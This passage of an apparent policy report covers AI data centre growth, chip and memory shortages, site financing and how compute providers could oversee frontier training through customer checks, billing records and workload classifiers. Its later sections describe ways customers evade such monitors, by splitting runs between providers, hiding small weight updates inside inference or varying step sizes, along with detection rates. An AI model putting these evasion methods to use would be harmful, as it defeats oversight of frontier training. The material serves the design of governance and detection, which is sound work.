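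Power capacity at the record sites has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year and computing capacity by a factor of 3.3, so these sites have been getting roughly 40% more computing out of each megawatt every year. A limit on electricity therefore restricts training less than the power figures suggest.

Power may now be growing more slowly. Planned expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly keep to the trend into early 2027, but the three record sites that Epoch AI expects in 2028 each have about half the power the trend predicts. A line fitted to past and planned records bends at the present, after which power doubles every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because the estimates are rough and construction dates can move earlier or later.

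If the largest sites grow more slowly, more providers could match the largest one. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the five largest sites by planned size have five different owners: Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of IT power, and the smallest of the five 1,531 MW. If no provider can get much more than two gigawatts in one place, the leader can't build a site much larger than the others'.

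Projects run late, but most known delays at the biggest sites are a matter of months. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e that month, but by September it had moved the date to October. It had also expected Meta's Prometheus to reach a million H100e by October, but its estimate in late November was 770,000. Some of that gap may come from revised estimates rather than slow construction. Microsoft had a longer interruption in Wisconsin, where it paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

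Delays like these help explain why AI developers have started looking for much smaller sites. CNBC reported on 18 September 2026 that Anthropic was seeking sites of 20 to 30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries. OpenAI was exploring similar projects in the Nordic countries, and both were in talks about sites in the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) presents the search as a way to get capacity while the gigawatt projects lag. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, 李's Chinese-language summary of the CNBC report, quotes the analyst Jabez Tan as saying that a few megawatts at a site with power already connected can be more practical than waiting for a large block of power in one place.

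Tan also says that small sites suit inference, because separate clusters can answer separate requests. But such sites would add few providers capable of frontier training. A site with 30 MW of IT power and Blackwell chips could hold about 35,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days but only about an eighth of what a run of 10^27 FLOP would need in the same time. Small sites may help training mainly by taking over users' requests, if that frees capacity at large sites.

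### Does the advantage go to early companies or rich ones?

IFP's report clearly sets out the view that power is the binding limit. It estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while American generating capacity was on course to grow by only 30 GW. Much of that growth would come from wind and solar, which can't run a data centre around the clock without storage or backup power. On this view, the companies that secured large sites early will keep their lead because nobody else can get the electricity. The number of providers able to do the largest runs should stay flat or fall as runs grow, and new ones should appear mainly abroad, in countries with spare power.

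The opposing view is that the number of providers depends on how many companies can finance the chips, and that a rich newcomer should be able to join within a couple of years. If generators make up about 7% of the cost of a site, a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay far above the usual price for power, and it has a strong reason to. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt. If a company has to earn that $26 billion back over five years, each month that finished servers sit without electricity costs it more than $400 million. A three-month delay would cost nearly half as much as the generators.

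The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the second view. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so they can't all have had to wait ten years for a new line. xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse long after the rush for power had begun, and by June 2026 the site held the record for IT power. IFP's warning that most new capacity would have to go abroad hasn't come true for the largest sites. All six companies that could do a 10^27 FLOP run in November had their biggest tracked site in the United States. However, Epoch AI's coverage is less complete in other countries, and IFP's forecast runs to 2030.

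Companies that lack power can also rent it from someone who secured it early, as Microsoft does at Fairwater Atlanta. According to 李, Anthropic has agreed to rent about 460 MW of computing in West Virginia from Nscale for about $45 billion. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that would be about 545,000 H100e, nearly twice what a 10^27 FLOP run needs. Nscale's site in Portugal had only 32,000. Anthropic has also held early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt directly from a data centre developer, to rely less on cloud providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. In such deals, the company that got the site early collects rent and the one that brings the chips becomes the compute provider, so early access to power is valuable but doesn't have to reduce the number of providers.

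The first view is more accurate about timing. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for power 20 MW at a time, which suggests that money alone could not get them all they wanted at once. The next two power records that Epoch AI expected after June were both expansions of sites that were already among the leaders, New Carlisle and Colossus 2. A company starting today can pay to skip some of the queue, but it will probably still be a year or two behind a company that only has to add buildings.

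Local opposition is most likely to change the balance. A company can get a turbine sooner by paying more, but it can't pay to avoid a state's ban on new data centres. If freezes like the one in Texas last and spread, sites that already have permission will become much more valuable, and competitors will find it harder to catch up with the companies that own or lease them.

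## How far do chips, memory and money limit the number?

An AI chip passes through a chain of factories, and for most stages only one to three companies can do the work. Nearly every stage was short of capacity in 2026. Companies early in the chain sell to other manufacturers and may never deal with a cloud company, so their shortages limit the total number of AI chips that can be made each year. Contracts and deposits later in the chain do more to determine which compute providers get those chips.

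### Lithography and fabrication

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The latest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The two other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have no working EUV product, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

ASML could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. By October it no longer expected this to be enough to meet demand in either year. Some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

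ASML sells to the companies that make processors and memory. TSMC in Taiwan makes most AI processors, and its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips built for AI) used its technology. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories but have won much less of this business.

Fabrication was the easiest stage for AI companies in 2025, because phones and PCs use the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of advanced processor production that year. They could therefore outbid phone makers when they needed more.

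Getting advanced chips made is becoming harder. Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that this process and the newer 2-nanometre one were in short supply. Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations, and Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity.

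### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor, close enough to feed it data very quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Memory is probably the scarcest component of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of their component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

In October 2026, SK hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, as 권 and 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. Customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. "Sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

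Other evidence supports SK hynix's account of a shortage, which the company has reason to exaggerate as a seller. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Some customers are also putting fewer layers in each memory stack to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory.

The contracts show how a shortage favours some buyers over others. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the large cloud companies. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of the same investor call, says the agreements usually last five years, keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits to make sure that customers place the orders they promised. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that major customers had offered to pay for new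 production lines at SK hynix, and even for the EUV machines to equip them. A company has to be very rich and confident of its needs years ahead to make such an offer.

After fabrication, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. This packaging method, called CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded capacity and the shortage eased, but by July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, was again calling capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Intel offers a rival method called EMIB.

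Packaging capacity can probably grow sooner than memory supply. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts delivery times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, whereas SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

The four big American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025. A start-up with a better chip design would therefore struggle to get its chips made in large numbers, and a provider that can't get enough chips from those four has almost no other suppliers. US export controls also block most HBM sales to China, which makes it harder for Chinese providers to build sites as large as American ones.

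### Who gets the finished chips

Nvidia has more than 80% of the AI GPU market, by the OECD's figures, and uses its size to reserve components early. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. While chips are scarce, Nvidia also strongly influences which customers receive a new model first. In November, its newest system, Vera Rubin, was shipping to Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius.

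The neoclouds' place on that list fits Nvidia's sales figures. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter. The other $47.5 billion came from a group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to this group had nearly tripled in a year, and its share rose from about 31% to 44%, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%.

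However, the shift toward smaller buyers may have stalled since January. The hyperscalers' 56% is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for the big five in January, though the two categories don't match exactly.

Nvidia also supports some of its customers financially. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which roughly $150 billion is for customers. Nvidia has an interest in having many customers, especially as Google and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, make competing chips.

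The chips also need switches and cables to work as one machine. Nvidia sells its own networking equipment, and Broadcom makes chips for network switches. Epoch AI's component estimates leave out networking, so its scarcity is harder to judge. A provider that buys complete Nvidia racks gets much of the networking equipment with them, so the wait for networking is partly the same as the wait for chips.

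### Chips designed in-house

About three quarters of Google's AI compute comes from its own TPUs, which, according to Epoch AI, account for its lead over every other owner. Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips but make far fewer, so they depend mainly on Nvidia, as do Oracle and CoreWeave.

Designing its own chips saves Google a lot of money. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so about a quarter of what a customer pays covers the direct cost of the product. Google avoids most of that markup, although Broadcom, its partner on TPUs, also earns a profit. Google also doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate its newest chips.

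A company that designs its own AI chips doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's, but it still has to compete for supply from TSMC and SK hynix. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need advanced processors, HBM and CoWoS packaging, just as Nvidia's chips do.

In-house chips also matter to a regulator trying to locate AI compute, because Nvidia's sales records would account for most of the compute at Microsoft or CoreWeave but no more than about a quarter of Google's.

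### What a site costs

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. The paper's typical campus is 200 MW and costs $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that, $5.6 billion, goes on computing equipment, including about 1,170 racks with 72 Nvidia GPUs each. The building costs $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure costs $0.4 billion.

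Van Nieuwerburgh's total of $41 billion per gigawatt is further from Epoch AI's $38 billion than it seems, because Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, while Epoch AI's is IT power only. Per gigawatt of IT power, the $41 billion becomes about $49 billion.

The table applies Van Nieuwerburgh's figure to the run sizes used earlier, assuming a site gets as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 does.

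| Run completed in 100 days | H100e needed | Power for the whole site | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | $0.12 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | $1.2 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 294 MW | $12 billion |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 870,000 | 882 MW | $36 billion |

Many companies could afford a site for a training run at the EU's threshold, and a fair number could afford one at California's. Most could not afford one at 10^27 FLOP, but the hyperscalers could. In 2020 the big five together spent about $97 billion on capital projects. By 2025 their yearly total had passed $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, enough for 13 of the $12 billion sites.

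A developer that rents needs much less money at the start. About $8 billion of the $12 billion is for computing equipment. If the provider spreads that cost evenly over five years, 100 days of use comes to roughly $450 million, plus a share of the building, the electricity and the provider's profit. But a provider will seldom build a site for one 100-day customer, because it and its lenders want a commitment lasting years.

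### Borrowing against a lease

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres with cash from their businesses. In 2026 their capital spending should exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, and Epoch AI expected this to happen in the third quarter. They have borrowed to cover the difference. According to Chicago Booth (2026), they issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026.

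They also rent more buildings that other investors own. Meta's Hyperion campus is the largest example, and an earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper sets out the terms. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion to help fund a site of about 2 GW. Meta will rent the campus for up to five four-year terms starting in 2029. It can leave at the end of a term, but if the property then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

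Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. The whole project costs about $30 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the building and power supply alone would cost almost that much, so Meta is presumably paying for most of the chips separately.

Lenders like these deals because Meta is almost certain to pay its rent. Neoclouds and AI developers find it harder to get financing. A neocloud often rents a building with electricity but no computers, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* calls a "powered shell", and installs its own servers. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that lenders prefer tenants with high credit ratings, so neoclouds may need a guarantee from a stronger company or a loan secured on the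 GPUs. SemiAnalysis adds that private equity firms often bring the parties together.

A long contract with a large customer can make up for a short financial record, because the lender can count on the customer's payments. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for it, most of it to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and the rest to build five data centres for them. Neither Anthropic nor Google had to borrow the money. The roles are split as follows:

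- AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the purpose, can borrow up to $34.5 billion to buy the TPU racks, which it leases to Anthropic for five years.
- Site developers and their partners own the buildings through separate companies, which have borrowed about $15.2 billion. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer is TeraWulf.
- Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space and operating services to Anthropic.
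- Broadcom covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the rack debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google does something similar for the buildings if Fluidstack stops paying.

The lenders are mostly investment funds rather than banks, an arrangement known as private credit. They release the money for the racks in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. The largest portion with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because the unsupported lenders are repaid last.

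The count of providers lists Lake Mariner under Fluidstack, which runs the site. Anthropic uses the site, but neither company owns the buildings or the leased racks, so a regulator that wrote only to the owners would miss both companies.

### If one of the limits disappeared

Even if every company could borrow as much money as it wanted, chip production would stay about the same until new factories opened. SK hynix has promised most of its output for the next three years, and ASML can't supply all the machines chipmakers want in 2027 and 2028. Extra money would mostly raise prices, at least at first.

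However, the number of providers can change even if the supply of chips is fixed. The equipment for a 10^27 FLOP site costs about $8 billion, which is less than 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter, so even during the shortage Nvidia sells enough equipment for about 13 such sites a quarter. This doesn't create 13 new providers each time, because existing large customers buy most of the equipment and many buyers spread their chips over several sites. If newcomers had unlimited money, some would outbid the present buyers, and the number of providers would probably rise while the total number of chips barely changed.

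If chips were plentiful but lenders were as careful as they are today, chips would become cheaper, because Nvidia could not keep its current gross margin in a glut, nor SK hynix its profits. Sites would then need smaller loans, so more companies could raise the money. Ending the equipment shortage would therefore ease the money limit too, whereas easier financing would increase competition for scarce equipment. Equipment is clearly a tighter limit than money on the world's total computing capacity.

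Chips may stay expensive for some time, because people want to use AI more than the hardware allows. Researchers cited in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold.

Money matters more for keeping up with the leaders. A 5 GW campus would cost about $205 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a quarter of what the five hyperscalers together were due to spend in 2026. Cheaper chips wouldn't help a smaller company catch up, because the hyperscalers could buy more of them too. If chips were plentiful, there would probably be many more providers able to do a 10^27 FLOP run, but still only a few at the very top.

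Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case is good evidence that lenders will finance a fast-growing developer's computing before the revenue arrives, but Anthropic was one of the most attractive customers in a boom. Even so, lenders provided only 13% of the money for the racks without Broadcom's support. Most companies that want to become providers won't have Anthropic as a customer or Google backing their rent.

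The boom would also have to last. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in American AI data centres to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways took in the nineteenth century. Many of the loans depend on the same few tenants, so a fall in demand for AI could cause many defaults at once. Lenders would probably stop lending to neoclouds first, while the hyperscalers could use their own cash to keep building, though more slowly.

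The number of providers could fall without any data centres closing. For instance, if Fluidstack stopped paying its rent at Lake Mariner, Google would have the right to take over the lease.

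## What can a provider see and stop?

A compute provider knows who is renting its chips, how many and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. It usually doesn't know what the customer is training, or whether anyone has tested the result for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers use what they do know to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They describe four capacities, and each comes down to fairly ordinary actions:

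- Securing systems: the provider guards its buildings and network so that nobody can steal a customer's model weights.
- Keeping records: the provider logs which customer used how many chips and when, so that investigators can trace a harmful model back to its developer.
- Verifying: the provider compares a customer's claims with its actual usage, for example when the customer says it is training several small models and not one large one.
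- Enforcing: the provider withholds the chips for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Record keeping and enforcement are the easiest tasks for providers, because they already keep detailed logs for billing and suspend accounts. They could also take milder steps, such as limiting how many chips a customer can use during an investigation. Stopping one model while the customer's other work continues is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it.

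Security is harder to guarantee. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a government-backed hacking group.

A provider that can cut off a customer must still decide when it should. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use very large amounts of computing power, and a way for developers to appeal.

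### The know-your-customer scheme

The identity checks come from an earlier proposal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the rules for banks to computing, an idea that Microsoft had also put forward that year. They suggested starting with a threshold equal to the training compute of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviewing it regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The scheme would work roughly like this:

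1. The provider collects the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it, and checks them against government registries.
2. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing for.
3. The provider adds up the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
4. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks loses access.
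5. The provider reports any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The high-risk profile might include companies on a US sanctions list and companies whose funding is unclear. Egan and Heim also suggest including requests for much more compute than the leading models typically use. This last criterion would flag every honest developer planning a record-breaking training run, so a report to the government could only be a reason to ask questions.

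Providers should rarely be surprised when a customer crosses the threshold. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it from the start.

Banking history suggests that rules alone are not enough. American regulators barely enforced the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so some customers split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. A customer could similarly split a training run between cloud providers.

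### What the provider already knows

Providers collect a lot of information for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim and colleagues categorized this information using published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers, conducted between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment: names, addresses, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
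| Billing: type of chips, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| The cluster: power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Individual machines: how busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| The work itself: code, training data, settings | No | The provider has nothing to check |

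Billing data are the most reliable because a customer can't easily use chips without the provider knowing. Identity data are easier to fake, and a determined buyer may hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators run their own checks on the largest customers, which is realistic only because there are so few such customers.

The last row contains much of what a safety regulator would most like to know. A provider can watch a cluster run at full power for two months without knowing whether the training data included virus genomes. It also can't tell whether the developer ran a safety test, or how the model did on it.

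### An example from a billing record

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 2.6 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips can do at most about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.0 × 10^26, which is California's threshold. The invoice gives the provider enough information to work this out and flag a possible crossing.

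With the warnings that Egan and Heim propose, the provider wouldn't have to wait for the run to end. At 40% utilisation, the customer uses about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass 50% of the threshold on day 30, 80% on day 47 and the threshold itself on day 59.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, and the run stays under the threshold if utilisation is below 39%. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the maximum number of operations the chips could perform. Heim and colleagues suggest replacing assumptions with measurements where possible, such as the number of operations the chips record or the rate at which they read from memory.

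Even an exact measurement of a customer's compute use would give only an upper limit on the size of the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final run, because developers try things out first. If the customer in the example used 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP on the whole project, the final run may have taken only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

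Billing records are therefore more useful for clearing customers than for catching them. A customer that rented only 5,000 H100s for 60 days can't have reached 10^26 FLOP on those chips, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. The provider can rule out nearly all of its customers this way and concentrate on the few that remain.

However, the clearance covers only one provider's chips. If the customer in the example rented 25,000 H100s from each of two providers, each would record about half the threshold. For developers that train first with one provider and then with another, Heim and colleagues suggest looking at how fast they use compute as well as the total, since a very high rate is a sign of a large run. A run split between providers at the same time is harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges with outside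 addresses and which addresses they are, but expects this to be difficult unless providers share information.

Competition law may restrict that kind of sharing, so Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on it. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

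### Is the customer training a model?

A customer with 50,000 H100s could be using them to answer users' questions, recommend videos or simulate proteins rather than to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was about 10% to 15%. These figures include research and inference as well as training, so frontier training runs used an even smaller share.

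The estimate is tentative. OpenAI published the power capacity of its data centres, but nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else. Epoch AI also had to assume how long chips take to start working after they are sold. The frontier developers' share is probably growing, since OpenAI's computing power had been increasing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. But a provider still can't assume that every large customer is a frontier developer, or that every frontier developer is using its rented chips for training.

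Heim and colleagues outline how a provider might tell these uses apart, a task called workload classification. The provider first lists the chip configurations it offers that are big enough for frontier training, which may be only a few. It then collects examples of known workloads on those configurations and uses them to write rules or train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories. Finally, the provider asks large customers to declare what they are doing, runs the classifier to check, and has staff follow up on unclear cases.

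The method works because training has a recognisable pattern. It takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text, because the chips must also calculate how to change the weights. In a large run, thousands of synchronised chips calculate at high power, then wait at lower power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because users' requests arrive at random. Frontier training also tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, with little traffic to or from the internet.

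### How accurate is workload classification?

In published tests, classifiers correctly identify undisguised work more than 95% of the time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The data covered 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without seeing the customer's code or data.

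A sensor outside the chip can identify workloads nearly as well as the chip's own readings can. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on AI models it hadn't been trained on. An outside probe matters most when the inspector doesn't trust whoever runs the chips, because software can forge the chip's own readings.

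A meter for the whole building would be the easiest to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second fluctuation in a facility's total power draw. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only in simulated data.

None of these tests comes close to the size of a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time. Larger runs may well be easier to spot, since the chips have to communicate more, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did better on several GPUs than on one, but that pattern may not hold for a run on 50,000 chips.

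Customers may also try to disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught only 43% to 87% of the training when the disguise was new to it. The hardest disguise to detect was inserting small updates, which affect only a few of the model's weights, into long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp had similar trouble detecting it until they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

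But disguising a training run slows it, by 28% to 69% with the four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. The only one that worked against the simulated building meter was to vary the amount of work in each step wildly. Kimpson and colleagues found in small experiments that this takes 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Their method still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. If the same overhead applied to large models, hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The provider would notice the customer's much larger bill.

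### What false alarms cost

False alarms are a bigger problem for everyday use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training and missed 1.1% of the work that was. Suppose a provider used it on 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were undeclared training runs. It would find all ten or nearly all, but it would also wrongly flag about 30 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

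Checking work against the customer's declaration may help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work and raised an alarm whenever the current departed from that pattern for several seconds. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a provider would surely combine readings from many chips, but nobody seems to have measured how much that helps.

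The method also depends on the first recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

A provider can set a classifier to raise fewer alarms, but the classifier will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator would probably accept false alarms to catch every run, whereas a provider would rather not bother paying customers. The provider therefore shouldn't make this choice alone. An alarm also shouldn't switch anything off automatically, because asking the customer for an explanation costs almost nothing, while leaving 50,000 H100s idle for a day wastes about $750,000 of equipment time at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

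### The privacy objection

Customers trust cloud companies with some of their most valuable secrets, on the understanding that the companies won't look at them. Requiring providers to monitor customers could break that trust and drive customers to providers in other countries. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, for the view that know-your-customer rules for the cloud conflict with other regulations, including privacy rules. The paper also casts doubt on whether monitoring customers' content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

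Records can also be misused. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Technical readings can reveal more than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research that recovered the design and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals such as power draw.

Supporters of monitoring answer first that it can be narrow. It would apply to a few companies using enormous amounts of compute, and European data protection law mainly protects people, not companies. Providers could keep the records themselves and report only when they had good reason to suspect a violation. They could also collect less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, and Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second. This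 answer seems good for chip-hours and basic power readings but is weaker for identity checks, which collect personal data about directors and owners.

Confidential computing is the usual proposal for checking claims about a customer's code or data without exposing them. Many recent chips, including the H100, contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that hides the customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The hardware can also issue a signed statement about what ran inside. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a certain score, and the provider or regulator could check the signature without seeing the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar idea for counting compute, using a tamper-resistant meter on the chip.

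In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that using them to check training runs was less developed than using them to check finished models. A signed statement also proves only what happened inside the sealed area. It can show that a test ran, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

Confidential computing can also make oversight harder. Egan and Heim point out that some providers sell it specifically to prevent themselves from seeing a customer's work. If customers use the sealed area but no rule requires them to prove anything, the provider learns less than before. It would still know how many chips it had rented out and for how long, so it could still do the calculation from the billing record.

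### Fewer companies to license and inspect

All of this depends on providers carrying out these measures, so someone has to check that they do. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing providers, as governments license the operators of other critical infrastructure, along with spot checks and training for their staff. The small number of providers makes this far more practical. With about ten companies able to do a 10^27 FLOP run, a regulator could assign a few specialists to each and learn its systems. It could also agree with providers on one format for records and, when one of them refused a customer, tell the others the same day. The customer would have few other places to go, so a refusal would limit it more than a bank's refusal does.

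Banking shows how expensive a larger system of checks can get. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. The federal agency that enforces the rules asked for $229 million for 2024. Checks on computing should cost much less, because they would apply to a few customers at a few companies.

Airlines may be a better starting point than banks for deciding what providers should have to do. An airline checks each passenger's identity, keeps a record and refuses boarding in certain defined cases. It doesn't have to work out what the passenger plans to do at the destination, whereas a bank has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious. A provider can easily check that a customer has a required permit, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a model will be dangerous, so its duties should be closer to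 an airline's.

Having few providers also means that each depends heavily on a few customers. An airline loses one fare when it turns someone away, while SpaceX would risk up to $15 billion a year by cutting off Anthropic, so a fine on the scale of the Bank of Boston's would not make it more willing to report a problem.

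## What if the provider is also the developer?

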